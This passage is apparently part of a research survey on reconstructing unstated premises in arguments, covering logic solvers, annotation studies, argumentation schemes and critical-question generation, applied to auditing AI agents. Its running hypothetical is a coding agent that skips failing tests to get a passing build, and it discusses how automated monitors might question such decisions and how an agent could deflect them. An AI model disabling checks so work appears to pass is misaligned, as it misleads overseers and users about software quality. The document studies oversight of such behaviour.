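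4. **Matching.** The system rewrites each atom, the smallest unit of a formula, as a short phrase and converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If an atom in the claim is close enough to one in the premises, the system treats the two as the same. "Tiger move" and "tiger walk" have a similarity of 0.85, well above the threshold of 0.6 used in the example. A separate inference model looks for opposites, such as a tiger walking and a tiger sleeping, and the system treats one as the negation of the other.
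5. **Solving.** A SAT solver, which determines whether any assignment of true and false can satisfy a formula, receives the premises together with the negation of the claim. If no assignment works, the premises entail the claim.

The matching step develops an idea from Hunter's *Understanding Enthymemes in Deductive Argumentation Using Semantic Distance Measures* (2022). Speakers often switch between words such as "dad" and "father", which a strict logical program would treat as unrelated symbols, so some looser matching is necessary. But it can produce wrong inferences, because similarity holds in both directions and entailment may not. A walking tiger must be moving, but a moving tiger may be running or swimming. Since the system treats "a tiger is walking" and "a tiger is moving" as the same atom, it would also infer the first from the second.

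The formulas also contain only "and" and "not". These can express *r → u* as *¬(r ∧ ¬u)*, but the translator mainly joins the relations in the graph with "and", so it would probably not translate "if the report predicts rain, take an umbrella" that way. When there are no negations, one conjunction of atoms entails another only if it includes all of the other's atoms. The solver then checks little more than whether each piece of the claim has a close match somewhere in the premises.

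### What the March scores measure

Feng and Hunter tested the system on two datasets. ARCT consists of short arguments, each with one helpful and one unhelpful candidate premise. ANLI consists of pairs of events from a story, each with a better and a worse explanation of how the first event led to the second. The researchers treated the first event as the premise and the second as the claim. For each setting, the table gives the proportion of 250 items for which the solver reported entailment.

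| Premises added | ARCT | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.276 | 0.496 |
| The dataset's own | 0.292 | 0.520 |
| One generated statement | 0.480 | 0.624 |
| Two generated statements | 0.496 | 0.660 |
| Three generated statements | 0.560 | 0.716 |

Feng and Hunter call these figures entailment accuracy. Every item had the label "entailment", so a program that always gave that answer would score 1.

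The first row is the most worrying because the solver reported entailment for 124 of the 250 ANLI items before anyone had added a premise. The dataset exists because its stories have a gap in them. In one, Jane is a professor who teaches piano, which doesn't entail the next event, that she spends the morning sipping coffee and reading a book. The table counts the 124 items as successes, but most are presumably false alarms caused by loose matching.

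The dataset's own premise added only six items to that total in ANLI and four in ARCT, while three generated statements added 55 and 71. A system that requires entailment will mark down a premise that doesn't entail the conclusion, however natural it is, so these counts don't show that the language model writes better premises than people do. In Jane's case, the dataset's explanation is that none of the students had a lesson that day. This is a good explanation, and probably the one most readers would supply, but it doesn't entail coffee or a book.

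The generated chains had two advantages in this test. The model could see the claim and was told to end with it, so its statements were likely to use similar words, which make a match more likely. Longer chains also provide more statements to match. In classical logic, adding a premise can never undo an entailment, so the score would probably rise with length even if the extra statements were false. Some of the gain may come from steps that were missing, but we can't tell how much from the table.

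A second test did include wrong answers. For each item, the system had to report entailment for the helpful chain and no entailment for the unhelpful one. Feng and Hunter report F1 scores, which combine how often a verdict is right with how many of the relevant cases are found. With three generated statements and the most favourable thresholds, the F1 score for entailment was 0.67 on ANLI and 0.58 on ARCT. With equal numbers of both kinds of chain, always answering "entailment" would also score 0.67. The scores for non-entailment were better, at 0.75 and 0.72, against 0.67 for always answering "no entailment". So the system can tell the chains apart to some extent. But the language model had been prompted to end one chain at the claim and the other somewhere else, so a reader could often tell them apart by the last statement.

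Feng and Hunter themselves say that the experiments compare fixed candidates and do not evaluate unrestricted generation.

### Giving the generator the answer

Feng and Hunter (August 2026) tried a similar system on harder material in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*. They took 420 pairs of statements from a collection of 112 short argumentative texts in which experts had marked which statements support or attack which. The pairs were split evenly between support, attack and no relation, with 140 of each. The system had to label each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

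Accuracy peaked at about 0.43 without added premises. It reached 0.51 with one generated premise and 0.555 with a chain of four, then fell slightly with a fifth.

However, the researchers told the language model in advance whether to connect the two statements or set them against each other. The model generated nothing for neutral pairs, so the presence of a premise shows that a pair isn't neutral. A program that ignored the content of the premises could label all 140 neutral pairs correctly, guess between the other two labels for the rest, and get about 280 of the 420 pairs right. Its accuracy would be 0.67, well above the system's 0.555.

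This matters less for the paper's main question, which is whether a language model can supply premises that make a *known* relation logically explicit. The best measure of that is recall, the proportion of pairs for which the solver confirmed the relation the model had been asked to establish. Recall rose during the experiment from about 0.34 to 0.51 for entailment and from 0.31 to 0.52 for contradiction, so even by the end the solver rejected nearly half of the model's chains, although the model had been given the answer.

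Those rejections show that the solver doesn't accept everything. They are much weaker evidence that the rejected premises are bad, because a parsing error or a similarity score just below the threshold can make the solver reject a good one. In the 2025 paper on quality criteria, Ben-Naim and colleagues describe translating ordinary language into logic as an unresolved problem. A stronger language model could presumably translate more accurately than this parser, but it would also be better at writing chains that reach whatever conclusion the prompt requests.

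Longer chains can add premises that the person making the argument may not hold. In the paper's example, the premise is that landfills produce a lot of odour, and the claim is that they are a bad way to handle rubbish. When asked for one linking premise, the language model wrote that odour is a negative environmental impact, which the person making the argument would probably accept. When asked for six, it wrote that odour indicates poor decomposition, that decomposition releases harmful gases, that these pollute the air, that polluted air harms health, that health hazards show inadequate waste management, and that inadequate management makes landfills a bad solution. Someone could object to the smell without believing any of these six statements. The sixth nearly repeats the claim, and this happened so often that Feng and Hunter always discarded the sixth step.

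### Bridges built to order

A premise that passes the solver connects the stated reasons to the claim, at least as the system has translated them. Passing is evidence that a premise is the right one only if right premises pass more often than wrong ones. Feng and Hunter could have tested this by asking the language model to connect the neutral pairs too, and counting how many of those chains the solver accepted. If it accepted about half, as it did for the real arguments, then passing would not help an overseer judge whether the reasons and the claim were connected to begin with.

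The number may well be high, because the March prompt already asks for chains from the same premise to opposite conclusions, and a capable model can nearly always produce them. Given the agent's two reasons for skipping the tests, the model could write that the tests are outdated, that outdated tests block good releases, and that skipping them unblocks this one. It could also write that date errors reach customers, that these tests catch date errors, and that the release should wait. Both chains could pass if the translation into logic succeeded.

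*Enthymemes* makes a related objection to human reconstruction, calling it mistaken in principle to assume that the smallest repair that removes an argument's defect is the right one. An automated system can produce repairs more easily, so finding one is even weaker evidence that it is the right one.

A more demanding test would hide the agent's decision from the language model that proposes the premises. The model would read only the agent's reasons and its actions on earlier tasks, then write down what the agent seemed to be assuming. The solver would then check whether these assumptions led to the agent's actual decision. A premise that passed would at least have predicted the decision, because the model proposed it without knowing what the decision was. Many premises could still predict the same decision, so the overseer would need cases in which they predict different decisions.

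Logic is more useful for rejecting candidates. A consistency check can exclude any that contradict the rest of the trace, and an entailment check can show that a candidate such as P1 is not enough on its own. These checks need only a few formulas, which a person could write and inspect by hand.

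## How well do people and language models recover premises in ordinary text?

Someone has to propose a premise before a solver can reject it. Over the past ten years, computational linguists have measured how well people and programs propose missing premises for ordinary arguments, mostly from online comments, tweets and student essays. They have studied three tasks. In detection, a program decides whether an argument leaves something out. In selection, it picks one of two candidate premises. In generation, it writes the premise itself. In the skipped-tests example, detection would mean noticing that the agent's two reasons don't suffice for its decision, selection would mean choosing between P2 and P3, and generation would mean coming up with either one unaided.

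Researchers usually score programs against people's answers, so a program's score means little unless we know how much people agree with each other.

### How far people agree

Boltužić and Šnajder (2016), in *Fill the Gap! Analyzing Implicit Premises between Claims from Online Debates*, gave three annotators 500 pairs of claims about marijuana, gay rights, abortion and Barack Obama. Each pair consisted of a claim a user had posted and a main claim that earlier annotators had matched to it. The three annotators had to write the premises that led from the user's claim to the main claim, with no further instructions. One wrote 3.6 premises per pair on average, another 2.6 and the third 2.0. The third also judged that 14.5% of the pairs didn't match at all, compared with 1.2% for the first.

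In one post, a user joked that marijuana would bring a few hours of empathy and then enough paranoia to start a third world war. The main claim was that legalising marijuana causes crime. One annotator linked the joke to this claim with six premises, including that paranoia causes war, that war causes aggression and that aggression is a crime. Another wrote only that marijuana leads to irrational paranoia, which can lead to crime. The user could easily accept the second version but reject most of the first.

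On average, the annotators' premises for the same pair had only 32% of their words in common. This probably understates their agreement, since people can word the same premise differently. But the numbers of premises and refusals also varied a lot, and they don't depend on wording in the same way.

Boltužić and Šnajder also classified 50 of the premises about marijuana and found that 85% stated facts, 9% expressed values and 6% recommended policies. The sample is small and covers only one topic, but it suggests that people who fill gaps think of facts first. Annotators of the agent's trace might likewise think of the release rules (P1) or the faulty tests (P2) well before they think of what the user cares about (P3).

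Stricter instructions help people recover premises. Becker, Korfhage and Frank (2019), in *Implicit Knowledge in Argumentative Texts*, trained two annotators with a background in linguistics and asked them to connect 719 pairs of statements using the fewest and simplest sentences possible. For the claim that capital punishment is not a solution because the courts may make mistakes, the annotators added the premises that courts decide on capital punishment and that mistakes don't lead to solutions. General statements like the second premise made up 84% of the added clauses, compared with 64% of the clauses in the texts themselves, which fits Toulmin's idea that the missing piece is usually a general rule.

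Becker and colleagues measured agreement by how far the words in one annotator's version would have to move in embedding space to match the other's. The average distance was 1.97. They considered this sufficient because an earlier German project had recorded 2.2 in its first round and 1.89 after its annotators had corrected and merged each other's work. The comparison is loose because the projects used different languages and nobody has established what distance counts as the same premise. An expert then turned the two versions into a single gold standard, so programs tested against it are compared with only one answer for each gap.

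*Finding enthymemes in real-world texts* reports the highest agreement, but it covers only sentences containing "let alone". For example, if a house can't accommodate the guests, let alone a room, the missing premise is that the room is smaller than the house. Two annotators chose from eleven such relations and filled in a fixed template for each choice. They agreed on the relation in 71 of 90 sentences, and in 69 of those 71 they wrote practically the same premise. The study reports this as 97% agreement, but 69 is only 77% of all 90 sentences. The annotators were the study's two authors and had designed the categories themselves. They expect lower agreement on arguments that use words like "because" and "therefore". Such arguments are much more common, and the agent's decision to skip the tests is one of them.

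Pastor and Oostdijk's study falls somewhere in between, since their annotators had detailed guidelines but worked on messy political tweets. Agreement on whether a tweet contained an enthymeme was 0.516 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It ranged from 0.32 to 0.76 across batches, and seems to have depended mainly on which three people were annotating.

Annotators who agreed that something was missing could still disagree about what it was. One tweet accused the authorities of using false data to recommend children's vaccines, called this an outrage and blamed socialist control. The first annotator supplied the premise that using false data in this way is outrageous and calls for action, the second supplied a claim about manipulated data serving a political agenda, and the third found no enthymeme.

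A program that reproduced the first annotator's answers perfectly would therefore still do badly against the second's. When a program is said to have found the missing premise, it has usually found a premise that one particular person also wrote, though some answers are still better than others.

### Noticing that something is missing

Human annotation is slow. Pastor and Oostdijk estimated that a trained annotator could get through about 7.5 tweets an hour, and their annotators found more than two hours a day "excruciating". An overseer with thousands of traces can't annotate them all by hand at this rate, so even a program that only showed where to look would be useful.

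Pastor and Oostdijk trained DeBERTa, a fairly small language model often used for classifying text, to detect enthymemes in tweets. One version learned from the majority verdict on each tweet, and a second learned from estimated probabilities that preserved some of the annotators' disagreement. On about 150 unseen tweets, the second version beat the first by three tweets. It found 36 of the 51 enthymemes and raised 31 false alarms. Its macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for tweets with and without an enthymeme, was 0.676. It classified about 69% of the tweets correctly, compared with about 66% for a program that always answered "nothing missing". They call the experiment preliminary.

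The detector also covers fewer premises than its name suggests. Nearly every argument leaves something out, so the guidelines told annotators to ignore a missing premise unless it took a stance on COVID-19 or immigration. An overseer would want a similar filter, to ignore P1 and flag P3, but somebody has to decide beforehand which premises to flag. Pastor and Oostdijk wrote a list of subtopics with examples, and during training their annotators' agreement rose most sharply once they had the list. Nobody has an equivalent list for everything a coding agent might wrongly assume.

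Stahl, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, created gaps in arguments instead of annotating existing ones. They selected the better essays from a set by learners of English and deleted a sentence that seemed central to the argument, but only if a language model judged that the sentences on either side could plausibly be adjacent. This gave them 17,762 arguments with a known gap, to which they added 22,327 examples marked at a place where they had removed nothing. DeBERTa correctly predicted whether a sentence was missing at the marked place 72% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common answer.

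The great advantage of deletion is that the researchers know what the author wrote. However, a sentence that an author chose to include may not be typical of what authors leave out. Stahl and colleagues also had readers compare 200 of the shortened arguments with the originals. The readers judged that 61% had become less sufficient, 29% were about the same and 10% had improved. So in nearly two cases out of five, the detector was learning to find a "gap" that hadn't weakened the argument. Some of the supposedly complete essays probably had gaps too, as Stahl and colleagues acknowledge.

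### Choosing between two candidates

Selection is easier to score because there is a right answer. The best-known test is the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT), from which Feng and Hunter took some of the arguments for their solver. Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017), in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, built it from readers' comments on *New York Times* debates, and crowdworkers did most of the writing.

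One commenter thought that declawing cats should be illegal because cats need their claws for defence and instinct. A crowdworker wrote a warrant, "most house cats don't face enemies", that would let the same reason support the opposite claim, that declawing should be legal. The warrant was then changed as little as possible to support the original claim, becoming "most house cats face enemies". A program is given the reason, the claim and both warrants, and has to choose the warrant that supports the claim. The dataset has 1,970 such items and cost about $6,000 to make.

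People found the task moderately hard, averaging 79.8% in a survey of 173. Those with extensive training in reasoning averaged 90.9%. Knowing the topic made no clear difference. The best early program scored 56%, barely above chance. The dataset's makers then ran a public competition, described in *SemEval-2018 Task 12* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018). Soon afterwards BERT, a language model from Google, scored 77%, three points below the untrained human average.

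Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found that "spurious statistical cues" in the wording accounted for all of BERT's result. When they built a version of the dataset in which the cues no longer helped, every model they tested fell to chance.

The five worked examples that Habernal and colleagues print show how such cues could arise. In three of them, only the wrong warrant contains a negative word such as "not" or "no". This is probably a side effect of the procedure, since denying something is an easy way to make a reason support the opposite claim. A program that always avoided the negative warrant would get those three items right without reading the argument.

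ARCT's design also offers a remedy, because the wrong warrant would be right if the claim were reversed. Reversing the claim therefore turns any item into a mirrored one with the same two warrants and the opposite answer. A program that uses only the warrants must get one of the two items wrong. Habernal and colleagues had already added mirrored items to their training data, hoping to help their programs, but the programs then did no better than random guessing. They suspected that the opposing claims were worded too similarly, but the mirrored items may have removed the cue the programs were using.

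The best recent result on selection comes from Ku, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLM Debate Unveils the Premise Left Unsaid*. Two language models discuss a pair of candidate premises over several rounds to decide which fits the context better. On a benchmark with two options per item, this was more accurate than a single language model and than earlier neural systems. Ku and colleagues attribute the gain to the models revising their answers in response to opposing views, not merely to having more attempts. Accuracy fell when they assigned each model a side to defend, which is a reason for an overseer to be cautious about having one model argue for P2 and another for P3. Niven and Kao's work is also a reason to check first, for any high score on selection, whether the wording of the options gives the answer away.

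Even a perfect score on ARCT would be of limited use to an overseer. The two warrants in each item support opposite claims, so a program can find the right one by working out which claim each one supports. The equivalent for the coding agent would be choosing between P1 and "a skipped test does not count as a pass". But P2 and P3 both support skipping the tests, so an overseer choosing between them has to work out what the agent had in mind, and ARCT doesn't test that.

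### Writing the premise

Chakrabarty, Trivedi and Muresan (2021), in *Implicit Premise Generation with Discourse-aware Commonsense Knowledge Models*, had too few annotated arguments to train a program to write premises, so they trained it mainly on about 50,000 very short stories with the middle missing. In one, Alex wants to attend an Ivy League college and later gets in, and the missing event is that he applied to Harvard. A language model called BART learned to fill in these gaps, then did the same for arguments, with the stated premise as the beginning and the claim as the end. In the best version, a second program also generated a possible intention behind the stated premise, such as "to learn more".

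The table gives this version's results on three sets of arguments. The last column is the share of 50 generated premises that at least two of three crowdworkers called plausible. The other scores are out of 100.

| Source of the arguments | BLEU-1 | BERTScore | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCT | 10.6 | 50.2 | 58% |
| Boltužić and Šnajder | 44.1 | 67.8 | 66% |
| Becker and colleagues | 15.6 | 53.4 | 56% |

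BLEU-1 and BERTScore both compare the program's sentence with a reference, which is the premise a person wrote for the same gap. BLEU-1 is roughly the proportion of the program's words that also occur in the reference. BERTScore uses embeddings to pair each word with the most similar word in the other sentence, then averages the similarities, so "physician" gets some credit for matching "doctor".

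Such scores mostly measure similarity of wording. Suppose the reference is P2, "the two tests are faulty and the code is right", and the program writes "the two tests are right and the code is faulty". Both sentences contain the same words, so BLEU-1 gives a perfect score to a premise that would make skipping the tests a serious mistake. BERTScore takes some account of context and would presumably give a lower score, but it would still rate the sentences as very similar.

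The opposite error, a low score for a reasonable warrant, is just as easy to produce. Habernal and colleagues suggest that the commenter on declawing might have been assuming "If cat needs claws for instincts, declawing would be against nature". This warrant shares no words with the dataset's "most house cats face enemies", so it would score zero on BLEU-1.

The table shows that word overlap can be a misleading measure of plausibility. BLEU-1 is about four times as high for Boltužić and Šnajder's arguments as for ARCT's, but the share of plausible premises rises only from 58% to 66%. One reason may be that people and programs both borrow words from the stated premise. For example, a user compared the new spending of Presidents Bush and Obama to support the claim that Obama had fixed the economy. The annotator wrote that Obama spends less than Bush, and BART wrote almost the same. Both sentences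 only restate the user's figures and don't explain how lower spending would have fixed the economy.

Human judges, unlike scores based on matching words, can accept a good premise that differs from the reference. One argument in ARCT is that states need special schools for the deaf because deaf students need more specialised education. The reference premise is that parents can't always enrol their children in a private school for the deaf, while BART's is that deaf students are not well served in the schools. Either premise would complete the argument.

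The judges in this experiment assessed whether a premise was grammatical, relevant and consistent with common sense, and whether it completed the argument. Their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56. These criteria favor charitable readings, so an odd premise would probably be rated lower even if the speaker really held it. Judges using them can also overlook the disputed part of an argument. To connect "vaccinations save lives" to "vaccination should be mandatory for all children", BART supplied the premise that vaccinations are the best way to prevent childhood diseases. An opponent of compulsory vaccination could accept both the stated premise and BART's and still deny that the state may compel anyone.

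In Ennis's terms, the judges were assessing needed assumptions. Someone would have had to ask the people who wrote the arguments to find out whether the program had recovered a used assumption. Boltužić and Šnajder say they can't analyse the premises the original authors had in mind, and the same limitation applies to most work in this field.

Stahl and colleagues deleted sentences from essays and trained BART to restore them, so they could compare each generated sentence with the original. They scored the results with BERTScore and ROUGE, which measures how much of the original sentence's wording appears in the generated one. The better version's ROUGE scores were 21.8 out of 100 for single words and 4.6 for word pairs. Telling BART the essay's topic and whether the missing sentence was a premise or a claim improved the single-word score by only 0.3. These low scores are hard to interpret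 because a different sentence might have filled the gap just as well.

BART and DeBERTa are tiny by 2026 standards, and a current model would almost certainly write more plausible premises, so the figures from 2021 and 2023 don't show the limit of what models can do. More plausible premises still wouldn't settle what a complete argument should contain, because theories of argument differ on this. According to Pastor and Oostdijk, a 2025 survey by Sviridova, Cabrio and Villata covers some theories that emphasise persuading an audience and others that emphasise rebuttals or an argument's role in a dialogue.

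Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, tested larger models on one kind of gap, the steps between a cause and its effect. They took 276 cause-and-effect pairs from discussions of climate change on Reddit and X and asked nine models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek R1, for every chain of events that could connect each pair. The models produced 16,230 chains, with o1 writing about nine per pair and Mistral Nemo about four.

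Many of these chains are compatible with each other. Climate change can endanger species both by shifting the seasons so that animals breed at the wrong time and by making the oceans more acidic and disrupting marine food webs. Someone who says that climate change endangers species may have had either mechanism in mind, or both, or none, and listing more good chains doesn't help determine which.

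Ten graduate students in communication then judged 36 of o1's chains, with four judges for each, without knowing that a model had written them. By majority vote, they accepted every causal link in 27 of the chains and found 24 coherent. But the judges barely agreed with each other, so another four might well have approved a different set. On Fleiss' kappa, another scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.084 for the causal links and 0.035 for coherence. Kappa can be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer, but here the majority failed to approve a quarter of the chains on causal links and a third on coherence.

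Replacing the students with language models would save time, but it would have changed many of the verdicts in this study. The models' judgements of whether a chain was sound differed from the students' on half of the 36 chains, about what coin tosses would produce. Allein and colleagues also found that when they swapped cause and effect, the models still answered yes about half the time. Some of those answers are defensible, because melting ice causes warming as well as the other way round. The models also changed their answers when the question was reworded from "does A cause B?" to "is B caused by A?", which is harder to defend. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent. An overseer who wanted a model to grade recovered premises could start by asking it the same question in both forms.

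## What do argumentation schemes and critical questions add?

Boltužić and Šnajder's annotators worked without instructions and couldn't agree even on how many premises an argument left unstated. An argumentation scheme gives an annotator, or a program, a template to fill in. The standard catalogue, published by Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno in 2008, contains about sixty common patterns, such as arguing by analogy, from precedent or from expert opinion. Each pattern comes with critical questions, each covering one way that arguments of that kind fail. *TRACE* (2026), a method for auditing the decisions of AI agents, takes questions from this catalogue.

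Walton and Godden (2005), in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, point out that many argumentation schemes people used to dismiss as fallacies often create a reasonable presumption in favour of their conclusions.

### Two schemes in full

Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, use the scheme for argument from expert opinion:

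- Premise: E is an expert in field S, and claim A belongs to that field.
- Premise: E asserts that A is true.
- Conclusion: A is plausibly true.

It has six critical questions:

1. How credible is E as an expert?
2. Does E's expertise cover the field that A belongs to?
3. Does what E said imply A?
4. Is E reliable?
5. Do other experts agree with A?
6. Does any evidence support A?

Suppose that the coding agent had found a comment by the program's lead developer calling the two date-handling tests faulty, and had concluded from it that the tests were faulty (P2). An overseer could ask whether the developer knows the calendar rules in question, whether the comment refers to the current version of the tests, and whether anyone has run the code on dates with known answers. P2 would then be stated, but the argument for it would have unstated premises.

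Practical reasoning is the goal-to-action pattern that the agent's argument follows. Walton and Godden's version has five premises:

- Goal: I want to bring about A.
- Alternatives: As far as I can reasonably tell, A requires at least one of the actions B₀, B₁, …, Bₙ.
- Selection: I have picked one of these, Bᵢ, as acceptable or as the best.
- Practicality: As far as I know, nothing unchangeable stops me from doing Bᵢ.
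- Side effects: I prefer achieving A to refraining from Bᵢ.
- Conclusion: I must do Bᵢ.

In its three sentences, the agent states its goal (a green build by noon) and the action it chose (skipping the tests). The table lists the scheme's five critical questions as they apply to the agent.

| Question about | Put to the agent | What an answer could bring out |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative means | Could anything else produce a green build by noon? | That nobody can repair the tests or the code in time |
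| The best option | Is skipping the tests acceptable, or better than the other options? | That the agent has permission; perhaps P1 |
| Possibility | Can the agent skip the tests? | That it can change the test settings |
| Side effects | Would skipping them do any harm? | P2, if the agent expects no harm; P3, if it expects harm that the user would accept |
| Conflicting goals | Does the agent have another goal, such as correct dates, that might conflict with a green build? | P3, if the agent ranks the green light higher; P2, if it thinks the dates are right anyway |

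P2 and P3 appear in the same places because either could support the side-effects premise. The agent could prefer a passing build to leaving the tests on because it thinks the tests are worthless, or because it thinks the user doesn't mind wrong dates. The scheme therefore directs an overseer, even one who hadn't thought to ask about harm, to the point where the two premises differ, but it can't show which premise the agent relied on.

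P1, the premise that a skipped test counts as a pass, is easy to miss. None of the five questions is directly about whether skipping the tests would turn the build green, and the one about *other* means presupposes that it would. *Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) uses a shorter version of the scheme in an argument for raising the minimum wage as a means to a fairer economy. That version includes a separate premise that the action is a means to the goal, and in the agent's case this premise depends on P1. An overseer therefore has to check the completed template as well as ask the questions.

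*Designing Critical Questions for Argumentation Schemes* recommends pairing each question closely with a premise, which would close this gap. It also recommends making the questions open-ended, which would help because an agent can answer "Would skipping them do any harm?" with "no", but has to describe a consequence to answer "What would customers see if the tests were right?"

### Who has to answer

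A critic who asks whether skipping the tests would do harm hasn't claimed that it would, and the agent hasn't given evidence that it wouldn't. This leaves open whether the critic must find some harm before the plan is rejected, or the agent must rule out harm before it is accepted.

Gordon and colleagues describe two theories. On the shifting-burden theory, asking the question is enough, and the argument fails unless the arguer answers it. On the backup-evidence theory, the critic must first produce some evidence. Gordon and colleagues think that each theory suits some questions, so their model, Carneades, turns critical questions into premises of different types:

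- The arguer must support an *ordinary premise* from the start.
- An *assumption* holds until somebody questions it, and then the arguer must support it.
- An *exception* defeats the argument, but only if the critic establishes it.

In a murder trial, for example, the prosecution must provide evidence of a killing and of malice, which are ordinary premises. The court assumes that the law against murder is valid unless someone questions it. Self-defence is an exception, so the defence has to raise it.

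One account of arguments from expert opinion treats it as an assumption that the expert is credible and that supporting evidence exists, since experts are usually credible in their own fields and usually have evidence. It treats unreliability and disagreement with other experts as exceptions, because it is easier for a critic to find one instance of unreliable behaviour than for the arguer to prove there were none. The general principle is to give the burden of proof to whoever has better access to the evidence.

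An assumption in this sense is an ordinary unstated premise. An exception is a circumstance the arguer takes to be absent. Nobody could list every such circumstance, so omitting one is a much weaker reason for suspicion than omitting an assumption.

For practical reasoning, however, Walton and Godden find that a critic can ask any of the five critical questions in a weak sense, to probe the argument, or in a strong sense, as an objection. If the critic asks about other options in the weak sense, the arguer can reply that they can't think of any and invite the critic to suggest some. That reply restores the presumption in favor of the argument, and the critic then has to show that the answer is unsatisfactory.

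That rule is reasonable for a conversation between two people, but an automated monitor needs almost no compute to ask a question. Suppose it reads 1,000 decisions a day and asks all five questions about each. If a question alone is enough to block an action, the monitor has 5,000 chances a day to stop the agents' work, and engineers will soon switch it off. If the monitor needs evidence before it can object, an agent relying on P3 can reply that it sees no side effects and carry on. A monitor that only reads finished traces gets no replies, so its default rule determines the outcome whenever it has no other evidence.

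The principle of better access suggests a compromise. The agent has just run the tests and can see which dates they expect, so it should have to support P2 when the monitor asks. The monitor may have the user's earlier instructions, so it could treat "the user has asked for correct dates" as an exception and look for it there. Gordon and colleagues say the choice between assumption and exception is a matter of policy and depends on the domain. A monitor's developers therefore have to make that choice.

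Overseers also have to decide how much evidence is enough. Gordon and colleagues define three proof standards. Under the weakest, "scintilla of evidence", P2 is acceptable if there is one defensible argument for it, even if there is an equally good argument against it. Under the strictest, there must be a defensible argument for P2 and none against it. An overseer might use the weak standard for a draft and the strict one for software about to reach customers. The agent's assurance that the tests are faulty shouldn't meet the strict standard, although researchers have begun to score models' answers to critical questions, as in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026).

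### Classifying first and completing afterwards

One way to automate reconstruction is to identify the scheme first and then look for something to fill its empty slots. Delas, Plüss and Ruiz-Dolz (2024) built a system that does this in *An Argumentation Scheme-Based Framework for Automatic Reconstruction of Natural Language Enthymemes*. A classifier based on a small version of BERT assigns each premise to one of twenty schemes. A program then forms every possible pair of premises within each scheme, and another classifier decides which pairs belong to the same argument. The system finds a premise's missing partner in an existing pool rather than writing a new one, though Delas and colleagues suggest that a language model could supply candidates.

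The scheme classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.93. The pairing step scored 0.78 with a single pair classifier for all schemes and 0.77 with a separate one for each, compared with 0.51 for a baseline without scheme classification. Sorting the premises by scheme cut the number of candidate pairs from 320,400 to 16,887. Recall was almost the same with and without schemes, so the gain came mainly from having fewer wrong pairs to reject. The precision scores imply that roughly four in ten of the pairs accepted by the single-classifier version were right, compared with about one in fifty for the baseline, so an overseer would still have to reject more than half of the suggestions.

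The test was also easier than a real trace would be. Delas and colleagues couldn't find enough arguments that people had labelled by scheme, so they used 3,888 computer-generated ones that experts had checked. Such arguments follow their templates closely, which presumably makes the schemes easy to recognise. Calvo Figueras and Agerri report that a 2021 classifier based on BERT was right only 27.5% of the time on a different dataset with seven categories.

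The twenty schemes don't include practical reasoning, so the system would misclassify the agent's argument. A developer could add the scheme, but the program could still find P3 only if somebody had put it in the pool, as with the logicians' store of background knowledge.

### How well models write critical questions

A language model can write critical questions without a pool of premises. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024) asked two models, Llama 2 and Zephyr, for the critical questions raised by 21 passages from political debates. Of the 495 questions the models wrote, 50 introduced new topics, 46 criticised views the speaker didn't hold, and 66 were general enough to fit any argument. Another 25 had other faults, and many weren't questions. After further checks that an answer could weaken one of the arguments, only 137 questions (28%) were left.

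For the skipped tests, a question about the company's privacy policy would introduce a new topic, and "What assumptions is the agent making?" would fit any argument. "Why does the agent think correct dates are unimportant?" would criticise a view the agent hasn't expressed. The last question is the most serious error for an overseer because it presupposes something close to P3. If it appeared in a monitor's report, a reader could easily take P3 as established.

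*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) followed with a larger benchmark of 220 passages from debates and online discussions, with 4,976 questions about them. Some questions came from scheme templates and others from a language model. Journalists and fact-checkers marked a question *useful* if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage, *unhelpful* if it was valid but unlikely to do so, and *invalid* if it was, for example, irrelevant or too general. They marked 61% of the questions useful.

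Eleven models then wrote three questions for each of 34 passages whose reference questions had not been published. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 56.65% of its questions rated useful on average across three automatic scoring methods, compared with 41.79% for the weakest model. These figures are probably a little low, because a question that matched none of the reference questions counted as a failure. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well do better.

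High scores don't require much variety in the questions. Claude often asked what evidence supported a claim, but it chose the claims well. For the agent's argument, asking for evidence of P2 would help, but the agent never states P2. Asking for evidence that only two tests still fail would be much less useful.

*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that used the same 34 passages as its test set. Thirteen teams submitted questions, and people judged the ones that automatic scoring couldn't match to a reference question. The winning team scored 67.6%, the runner-up 62.7% and the better of two simple baselines 52.9%. Each team submitted only 102 questions, so the winner had five more useful questions than the runner-up and fifteen more than the baseline.

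*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, in which one instance of GPT-4o wrote eight questions and another chose the best three. The first instance was given the relevant schemes for only half of the questions. In an earlier test with smaller models, 62.4% of the questions produced with this mixture were useful, compared with 57.7% without schemes and 56.5% with schemes throughout. The advantage may be partly luck, because three further runs of the mixed setup on a larger set of passages averaged only 57.2%.

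Choosing the questions was harder than writing them. With the smaller models, the selector reached 59.3%, compared with 55.9% for random choice and 93.5% for a perfect selector choosing from the same eight questions. An overseer's list may well include a good question that isn't ranked at the top. Calvo Figueras and Agerri also found that models barely agreed with the human verdicts when they labelled questions without human-labelled ones for comparison. In one passage, Donald Trump jokes that the mainstream media are the best person in Hillary Clinton's campaign. A model missed that the "best person" was the media and asked how the media had influenced this person. Another model marked the question useful.

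Like the plausibility ratings for BART's premises, these scores concern the assumptions an argument needs rather than the ones the agent used. A question about side effects would probably count as useful whether the agent had relied on P2, P3 or neither.

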